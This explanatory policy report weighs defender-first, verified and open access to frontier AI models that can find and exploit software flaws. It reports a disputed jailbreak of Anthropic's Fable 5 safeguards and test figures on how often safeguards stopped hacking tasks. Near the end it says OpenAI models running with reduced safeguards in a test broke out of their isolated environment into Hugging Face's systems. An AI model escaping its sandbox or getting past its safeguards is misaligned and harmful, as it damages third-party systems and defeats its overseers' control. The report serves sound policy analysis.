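# The costs and risks of restricting frontier AI capabilities to chosen defenders

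## How restricted access to frontier AI works

Restricted access to frontier AI means that a capability of one of the most capable AI models of the day is available only to users approved by a government or the company running the model. Companies mainly restrict capabilities in computer hacking, but also in biology. The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic announced a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to it to about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. OpenAI and Google now run similar programmes.

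The usual justification for restricting access is that attackers will probably get comparable models before long, and defenders who have one first can repair their software in the meantime. This interval is called the head start, and an arrangement designed to create it is called defender-first access, or "differential access" in the policy literature. Verified access is less restrictive because it lets anyone who passes checks of identity and purpose use the capability, with stricter checks for stronger capabilities.

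### One flaw, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw to break in, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the people who install it, so a flaw can stay dangerous long after someone has written the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch for it exists. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found "thousands" of zero-days. That figure does not measure how many of the flaws criminals had used.

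The same search for software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In November 2026, OpenAI officials told reporters that their company's model had found and validated a critical flaw in Brotli, a popular open-source tool for compressing data (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*). The flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on someone else's machine. To validate such a flaw, a tester has to trigger it and watch it work, which requires building most of an exploit. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's owners, and it now has a patch. An attacker who had run the same search a month earlier would have found the same flaw and could have secretly used it until someone else noticed.

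Flaws of this kind can go undetected for years. Anthropic used its model to find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program built into many other programs. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

### How a provider controls a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the provider (the company that runs the model and decides who may use it) keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. This lets the provider log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and after that nobody can monitor its use or take it back.

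Providers of hosted models also screen requests or answers with safeguard classifiers, which are automated filters that sort them by risk and block those in a forbidden category. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get past such safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* describes a disputed case from June 2026, in which Amazon researchers claimed they had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and got it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic replied that the bypass had not opened up the more sensitive capabilities it reserves for vetted users, but it trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time.

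A classifier screens requests with little information about who sent them. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a filter that allows the team's request will also allow the gang's. This is the practical reason for checking users as well as requests.

### Anthropic: from a partner list to three tiers

Anthropic called its April programme Project Glasswing and the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company named 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

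On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose them after consulting existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place.

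In the same June post, Anthropic said it could not yet offer the model to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards both strong and precise enough to stop misuse. About a week later it released Fable 5 to the public, giving up some precision in the safeguards. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work.

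Since then Anthropic has sold its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users. Its classifiers block exploit generation, penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system) and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic answers it with an older model. Mythos lacks some of these blocks, and organisations must apply for it through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks on Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, than on the previous version,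 and claimed that protection was no weaker.

On 6 October Anthropic ended Glasswing's closed list by merging Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. The merged program has three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks and exploit writing. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, flight operations and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members moved into this third tier without a new review for the models they already used.

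A test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a model below the Mythos class, shows roughly how much the access tiers differ. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the test used ten multistage hacking challenges, each tried five times. Without verification, the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

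Under the 2 December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews every Specialized applicant with the US government. An October version of the document also listed grounds for refusal, including an applicant's legal environment, the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies.

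### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started with broader access. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, grew in April 2026 from a pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research.

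OpenAI's two access tiers, Blue and Red, differed widely at launch in the demanding work they allowed. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's own figures, which TechRadar could not verify, for the kind of requests defenders make when analysing code and looking for vulnerabilities. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0%. If the figures are right, Blue changed very little for this class of request. Anthropic's test showed a similar pattern, with offensive work becoming available at the second tier. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier at either company.

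OpenAI's rules as of 30 November restrict Blue further for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue members, whereas Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and a commercial contract does not guarantee anyone access. Within Red, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a limited number of organisations, each of which needs separate approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

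Google has also restricted access to some of its models. In July it limited a smaller security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 30 September it announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and offered it first to selected defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* lists the first recipients as governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology platforms. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's top consumer plan were to come next, though Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google had announced no date for public release.

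The table compares the programmes, using the Anthropic and OpenAI rules as of late November and early December 2026 and Google's as of Argon's first release.

| Programme or tier | Permitted work | Who may get in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic; target two days |
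| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Anthropic; target two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Anthropic with the US government; no target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | OpenAI |
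| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Finding and validating exploitable flaws | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI |
| Google, Fairwind | Threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis, for defence or academic research | Vetted organisations, internal security teams only | Google |

Developers can also share the benefits of a restricted model without giving customers direct access to it. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code. The customer gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, because a malicious user cannot steer the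 model. OpenAI has a similar partner programme, in which security firms build its models into their products or use them on a client's behalf.

### The range of arrangements and their lasting risks

These arrangements range from a closed list, through verified access and public hosting, to open weights. The defenders' head start ends when attackers catch up. Three other risks last as long as access depends on a provider, and they differ by arrangement.

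Provider compromise is the loss of the provider's control over its model, its access system or the sensitive findings it holds. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, so it holds records of security work on important systems. OpenAI met resistance in the autumn when it told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. Its safety lead later told Johnson that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse and that members could still opt out of training.

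Political capture means using the power to grant or withdraw access for ends other than the public purpose that justified it. It is easier to favour or punish a member when there are fewer members and the criteria are vaguer. The danger remains when a model is widely available but still hosted. In June 2026, for example, a US government order suspended the public Fable 5 along with the restricted Mythos 5.

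A correlated failure affects many users at once because they depend on the same thing. It could be an outage, the withdrawal of a model, or a type of flaw the model regularly misses.

| Arrangement | Provider compromise | Political capture | Correlated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list (Glasswing at launch, GPT-6 Cyber) | Present; findings about critical systems sit in one place | Greatest; the provider picks members case by case | Present; few users, many of them critical |
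| Outputs only (Claude Security) | Present, though a stolen customer account yields less | Present | Present; reaches every customer of the product |
| Verified access (Defense Access, Daybreak Blue) | Present, with more accounts to steal | Smaller where criteria are public, but discretion remains | Present, across a wider group |
| Public hosting with safeguards (Fable) | Present | A government can still order a shutdown | Present, across the widest group |
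| Open weights | Nothing left to steal once the weights are out | None over copies already downloaded | No common off-switch; shared blind spots remain |

Open weights do best on all three counts, but attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else, and no provider can monitor how they use it. How serious this drawback is depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. Nextgov reported that by the end of June 2026, Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the leading US developers' models.

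### Questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement is about whether restricting access gives defenders enough time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A six-month delay is valuable if defenders can repair their systems in that time, but Anthropic itself identified the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, which depends on people and maintenance schedules as well as a model.

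Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic wrote in its post about the expansion that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. Whether someone accepts such a short list depends on whether they think a few large vendors can protect everybody downstream or think most losses fall on small organisations with their own neglected software.

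The risk of admitting more defenders depends partly on how well verification works. OpenAI tells applicants that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". If the checks are still good enough, admitting many more defenders adds little risk. If attackers can pass them, or steal the accounts of people who have, the added risk depends on what those attackers could already do without the model. Advocates of open weights and advocates of closed lists estimate this very differently.

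The hardest question to settle is how to weigh a steady benefit against a rare disaster. A head start for chosen defenders may prevent some harm every month. The theft of a provider's model or findings, a politically motivated cut-off of access, or a simultaneous failure across critical systems might never happen, but a single such event could do more harm than the head start had prevented in total.

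## The case for giving chosen defenders access first

Supporters of defender-first access argue that a new model capable of hacking is most dangerous in its first months, before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find. Anthropic researchers made this case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the day the company announced the model. They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but wrote that attackers might gain more in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

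The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The same capability helps attackers and defenders.
2. Attackers will get comparable models, but only after some months.
3. Flaws in a few widely used programs expose almost everyone.
4. The makers of those programs can fix the flaws for all their users.
5. A short exclusive period for those makers therefore removes more risk than it creates.

All four premises are empirical, but the conclusion also requires a judgement about how to weigh the repairs against the disadvantages of leaving other people out.

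### The evidence for each premise

Carlini and colleagues, who did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The clearest evidence of its skill at exploitation is a test using flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named this ability as one of the main reasons for withholding the model from general release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

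The difficulty of writing exploits has limited how many flaws attackers use. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that attackers have historically exploited 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities and that writing an exploit takes experts considerable time. But Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

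The second premise is a forecast. Anthropic's estimate in June was 6 to 12 months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that has made the most detailed case for defender-first access, reached a similar figure using a different method. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* started from an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and concluded that adversaries could reach Mythos's level by November 2026 or sooner. This forecast applies a lag in general ability to hacking, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

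The argument holds only if this delay is real but limited. If nobody else could build such a model, Anthropic could withhold it from everyone and defenders would have no reason to hurry. Defenders would also get no head start if attackers already had one.

Supporters also doubt that releasing a model to everyone at once would be neutral. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* argues that criminals could adopt AI faster than defenders because they face fewer legal and operational constraints. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), holds that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries.

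There is strong evidence that a few programs expose almost everyone to attack. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events, suddenly put millions of systems at risk. Anthropic likewise described its launch partners' systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface".

The fourth premise is the weakest. IAPS argues that one fix by a software maker can protect thousands of organisations without their doing anything, but this applies to flaws the maker fixes before release. After release, users have to install the patch. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits when given only a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. When they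 published, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

Supporters base their long-run case partly on the history of fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws when they first came into wide use, and they are now a standard defensive tool. But attackers had fuzzers too, so although this history supports the view that defenders eventually gain more, it gives little reason to think they need exclusive access first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives another reason for long-run optimism. Defenders control their own networks and can monitor all of them if they invest enough, whereas an attacker must achieve something while staying hidden.

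### An example: a flaw in a shared library

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose a software library used in thousands of products contains one serious flaw. Fifty maintainer teams get the model first, and each has a 5% chance per week of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it in the first week is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If one does, the maintainers take two weeks to write and test a patch, and publish it at the end of week 3. Every four weeks after that, half of the systems still exposed install the patch. If attackers get a comparable model after 26 weeks, about 2% of systems are still exposed.

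Now suppose everyone gets the model on the same day, including ten teams of attackers who are as good at searching as the maintainers. The chance that at least one of them finds the flaw before the patch comes out is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, and every system is exposed until the patch is released. A public release also brings in additional honest teams. If 500 join, one of them will almost certainly report the flaw on the first day, and the patch will come out about a week earlier. The attackers' chance of finding the flaw before the patch is still about 64%, because the maintainers need as long as before to write it.

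This is the best argument for an exclusive period, and it depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **A shorter head start.** If attackers catch up after 8 weeks, about 42% of systems are still exposed.
- **Slower patching.** If the number of exposed systems halves only every 13 weeks, about 29% remain exposed after the full 26 weeks.
- **No head start.** If attackers already have a comparable model, restricting access makes things worse. It shuts out the 500 extra teams, and the attackers' chance goes up from 64% to 79%.

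The example also leaves out attackers who study the published patch with ordinary tools while they wait for a better model. According to figures IAPS cites, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. At that speed, attackers could exploit the flaw long before most users had installed the patch, even if they never got the restricted model.

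### Choosing the approach and the defenders

The most detailed plan for deciding who gets access first is IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, which Shaun Ee and co-authors published in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos. This framework for AI developers sets out three approaches that become more restrictive as a model's hacking ability grows. Under all three, developers should still try to give defenders an advantage.

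| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders; can include open weights | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk | Verified users, in tiers | Vetting slows legitimate defenders and may favour well-resourced ones |
| Deny by Default | Highest-risk, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders | Less innovation, and most defenders go without |

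A developer using the framework first measures what its model can do. The suggested scale, from the UK's AI Security Institute, has seven levels, from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer rates several kinds of hacking separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Next, the developer sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries, because a narrow goal makes it easier to see which defenders are needed. The developer then assesses those defenders, picks one of the three approaches, and works out the company policies and technical controls to go with it.

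The framework ranks defenders by maturity, meaning how securely and quickly they can adopt the tools, and by criticality, meaning how much depends on them. Three groups get priority:

- **Keystone Defenders** are both mature and critical. Examples include Apple, which has more than 2 billion active devices, large cloud companies and national cyber agencies.
- **Low-Maturity Critical Actors** include many power, water and transport operators. They often run old equipment and have few AI specialists, so the framework suggests also working through the security firms that serve them.
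- **Force Multipliers** are skilled but less critical, such as independent researchers and universities. They have second priority, and would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's capabilities rose sharply.

Glasswing's launch partners were mostly Keystone Defenders. IAPS called the programme differential access but criticised it for apparently leaving out makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic later added organisations in power and water when it expanded the programme in June.

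Finding software flaws would solve only part of the problem for these sectors. Ee and co-authors looked at five attacks on critical infrastructure and judged poor configuration to be the main or only cause of each. In three of them, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability, so a head start in finding flaws would have done little to stop them.

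The framework also lets a developer offer defenders a service without giving them the model. The developer could search for flaws itself and notify the software's owners, or simulate an attack by a hostile state and report what worked. Anthropic's Claude Security is a limited version of such a service. A full attack simulation is harder to arrange because the operator may need access to the customer's most sensitive systems. If a government ran the service, customers might worry that it would keep the flaws secret for its own use.

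The framework is more useful for choosing defenders than for justifying restriction. It uses a model's capability as a stand-in for its risk, because estimating the real risk would require detailed study of how attackers would use the model. The framework acknowledges that without such study it is hard to justify restrictions or decide how strict they should be.

### The offensive overhang

Ee and co-authors also warn that restriction can create an "offensive overhang", in which most defenders go without the newest capabilities while a few states and companies continue to improve theirs. If one of those states or companies uses its model to attack, or a hostile group steals the model, the excluded defenders face an attack they have had no chance to prepare for. The longer the restriction lasts and the faster models improve, the larger this gap can grow.

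A longer head start gives the chosen defenders more time for repairs, but it also leaves everyone else further behind. This gap is already visible. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with Glasswing access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it.

The framework's main remedy is to choose defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. Organisations that those firms do not reach would need the kind of service described above.

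### What supporters concede

Anthropic presents the restriction as temporary. In April it said its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. In August it said Glasswing had given defenders a "window of time". It has also conceded that it may not be the right body to run such a programme permanently, and suggested that an independent organisation might take over in the medium term.

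Supporters accept that a head start will not prevent all the harm. Carlini and colleagues expected a difficult transition no matter how carefully developers released their models. They also advised defenders without Mythos to start using public models immediately, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. This advice weakens the complaint that excluded defenders have nothing to work with, but it means some of the defensive benefit never depended on restricted access.

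The argument may not apply to other dangerous capabilities. According to Just Security, the approach is uniquely effective for cybersecurity because defenders who discover a flaw can fix it almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in. In biology, someone who learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot send out an update that protects everyone, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

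Three developments would undermine the case for restriction. First, if filters could reliably stop attackers without blocking defenders, Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model would no longer apply. Second, comparable models could spread. Ee and co-authors suggest that developers may prefer Promote Access once open models match their own. Third, software makers might be unable to repair flaws before attackers catch up. An exclusive period would then produce a growing list of known but unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

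Even if each head start is short, restriction could last for years, because a more capable model can start a new exclusive period before the last one has ended. Anthropic's October rules cover future models as well as current ones. The company wrote in June that it expected to face the same problem again as models gained new capabilities.

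## The case for verified access for many defenders

Supporters of verified access want some control over who uses strong hacking models, but they object to a company or government picking the users by name and would rely on checks and monitoring instead. OpenAI is the main advocate. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), rejects both unrestricted release and limiting models to "a very small number of approved partners".

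The plan argues that attackers can already do serious harm with mid-tier models and will almost certainly get better ones. The people who have to stop them are spread across government agencies, hospitals, banks, water utilities, software suppliers and local councils. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, argues that the usual definition covers only people who watch for attacks on running systems, and should also include engineers who find flaws while building software. If those engineers are included, no list could name all the defenders.

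OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The objections are that no central office knows enough about thousands of organisations to rank them, and that refusing an organisation is unfair because it still has to face the attackers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that the company should not be the only judge of who gets its tools, and that defence should not be reserved for the largest companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*.

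### The government's role

OpenAI has also objected to governments choosing the users. In late June 2026, the US government let the company begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from those who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad (Axios' *Scoop*).

OpenAI had proposed a different role for the government earlier that month. It wanted the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, without the power to approve or block a release, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* in the newsletter thezvi.

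On 21 October OpenAI published a blueprint on cyber defence, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to help give defenders access to advanced AI while dealing with older problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

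OpenAI wants to give many kinds of defenders access quickly because time is short. Anthropic also thinks time is short, but it helped the makers of widely shared software first.

### How tiered verification is meant to work

OpenAI's April plan sets stricter checks and duties for users of more powerful or permissive models. The checks cover an applicant's identity, intended use and security, and how many other people the applicant's work protects. This last criterion resembles "criticality" in the IAPS framework, so OpenAI still ranks defenders to some extent.

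In the programme's April version, ordinary users kept the default safeguards. People who passed an identity check, which OpenAI automated for individuals, got existing models that refused fewer of the requests that could serve either attack or defence. Those who gave further proof that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also analyse compiled software without its source code. The later Daybreak tiers follow the same pattern. The plan lists further duties for users of the more permissive models, including legal statements about their use, minimum security standards and reporting of abuse.

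OpenAI continues to check users after admitting them. Besides filtering requests, it compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers and stolen accounts. Because this requires records, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models for customers whose contracts stop it from retaining their data, and for those who use the models through another company's platform. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added stricter account security and more frequent automatic reports to OpenAI during high-risk work, according to CyberScoop reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

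If OpenAI detects abuse or sees the risk rising, it can block more requests, reduce a user's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower tier or remove access. These measures can limit or stop further use, but OpenAI cannot take back an exploit the user has already copied.

Many small hospitals and utilities could not run such a model even if they passed every check. OpenAI wants to reach them through the security firms in its partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists possible safeguards for this work, including logging, human oversight and agreed limits on testing. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this arrangement moves more of the oversight risk onto the security firms.

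### The two errors of verification

A provider that verifies users can mistakenly admit an attacker or refuse a defender. Identity checks cannot prevent both errors, because they establish who someone is but reveal little about what that person intends. A criminal may have a registered company and a clean record, while an honest researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. If the provider demands more evidence, it will admit fewer attackers but refuse more defenders.

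The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100, or 1%, are attackers. The provider can set its check at one of three levels:

| Check | Defenders admitted | Defenders refused | Attackers admitted | Attackers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9,702 | 198 | 30 | 70 |
| Moderate | 8,910 | 990 | 10 | 90 |
| Strict | 5,940 | 3,960 | 2 | 98 |

The moderate check approves 90% of defenders and refuses 90% of attackers. Even so, about 92% of the people it refuses are defenders, because so few applicants are attackers.

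Each further tightening of access refuses more defenders for every attacker it keeps out. Moving from lenient to moderate keeps out 20 more attackers and refuses 792 more defenders, or about 40 defenders per attacker. Moving from moderate to strict keeps out eight more attackers and refuses another 2,970 defenders, or about 370 per attacker. The second step is worthwhile only if admitting one attacker does at least 370 times as much harm as refusing one defender.

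The reason for having tiers is that the harm from admitting an attacker depends on what the model can do. If a model adds little to what attackers can do with public tools, admitting an attacker does limited harm and a lenient check is enough. If it could help someone shut down a power grid, the harm might easily exceed 370 times the loss from refusing a defender.

Monitoring can improve the trade-off. If it stopped eight of the ten attackers admitted under the moderate check before they did any damage, two would remain, the same number as under the strict check, and the provider would have admitted 2,970 more defenders. Much of the case for verified access depends on how quickly monitoring works, because an attacker who needs only one exploit may be finished before anyone reviews the logs.

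The number of applicants also matters. With 100,000 applicants and the same share of attackers, the moderate check would admit 100 attackers. The additional defenders might compensate for this if each attacker could do only limited harm, but even the strict check would be too weak if a single attacker could cause a disaster.

The second error can also occur after verification, when a filter blocks a user's legitimate request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. A provider that counted only rejected applications would underestimate how often it turned defenders away.

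### Turning access into defence

Giving a defender access helps only if that defender can use the model effectively. In the Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. They compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which gains time but achieves little unless people use that time to produce and distribute vaccines.

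Their plan has three stages:

- **Triage** decides who needs help first, either because they serve many customers, as cloud companies do, or because an attack on them would cause great harm, as with water and power.
- **Translation** turns a general model into a tool that a hospital or utility can use. National laboratories could test such tools on digital copies of control systems before anyone uses them on real equipment.
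- **Distribution** gets the tools into use, for example by sending engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own.

Ee and Kraprayoon do not expect the market to do this without help, because under-resourced operators are a small and fragmented group of customers. They want governments to pay for some of the work and to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard. UPGRADE, a US health research programme, is for example already investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

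Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make a similar argument in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo to the US government. They warn that finding flaws faster can help attackers if the organisations using the software cannot repair it. Hospitals and utilities run all day, so every patch risks an interruption. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. They recommend that the government negotiate access for critical operators, and that developers and national laboratories build systems that suggest other protections when patching is impossible.

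Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, provide a formula that shows where the costs lie:

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

C_G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing fixes, and C_T of reviewing and releasing those fixes. N_c is the number of reports, and π_s is the share that are real security flaws.

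Suppose a project gets 100 reports and half are real. If the search costs $10,000 and the other three costs are $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, each fix costs $2,000. Making the search free would lower that only to $1,800. A model that also checks reports and drafts patches would save more, but maintainers don't get more time for review when they get more reports. Pesoli and colleagues expect this problem to be worst in open-source software.

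A joint project between OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits has run into this bottleneck. On 25 October, its dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The team had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466, or 23% of the findings. Some of the remaining 77% may not be serious. But this project had specialists to reproduce the problems and test the fixes, and most small organisations lack such specialists. Trail of Bits also found that 21 of more than 130 accepted changes had introduced new faults, although none broke a security protection.

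Skilled defenders can do much better. In November, OpenAI reported that Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, had used its models to help find six vulnerabilities in software for MikroTik routers. Staff directed the search and tested the results on real systems, and the manufacturer released fixes. A short list of major software makers could easily leave out a national team like this one. However, the example comes from OpenAI's own account of its successes and is weak evidence of what an average member achieves.

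These results affect how many people a provider should admit. Refusing a capable national team could leave serious flaws undiscovered, but refusing a small utility does little harm until it has staff to run the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its April plan that access alone is not enough, and it has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. The subsidy lowers the price of the model, but hospitals and utilities will also need people who can use it and fix the flaws it finds.

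### The reply from supporters of a short list

Those who prefer a short list answer that every added user gives attackers another account to steal, and a stolen account lets them bypass the identity check. If each member organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 22% with 50 members and over 99% with 1,000. This assumes that members are equally secure and that their losses are independent, but the risk would increase with membership under most other assumptions too.

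Limiting access to a few selected defenders does not remove the risk of stolen access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that giving them a powerful model creates a valuable target, and that its safety depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. Supporters of wider access can also reply that most stolen accounts would belong to lower tiers and so be less useful to an attacker, but this is true only if the strongest capabilities stay in the higher tiers.

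A verified and honest user can still cause harm if the model exceeds its instructions. In 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. OpenAI's October blueprint cites the incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. Identity checks would not have prevented it, and giving more users access to permissive models creates more chances for a similar failure.

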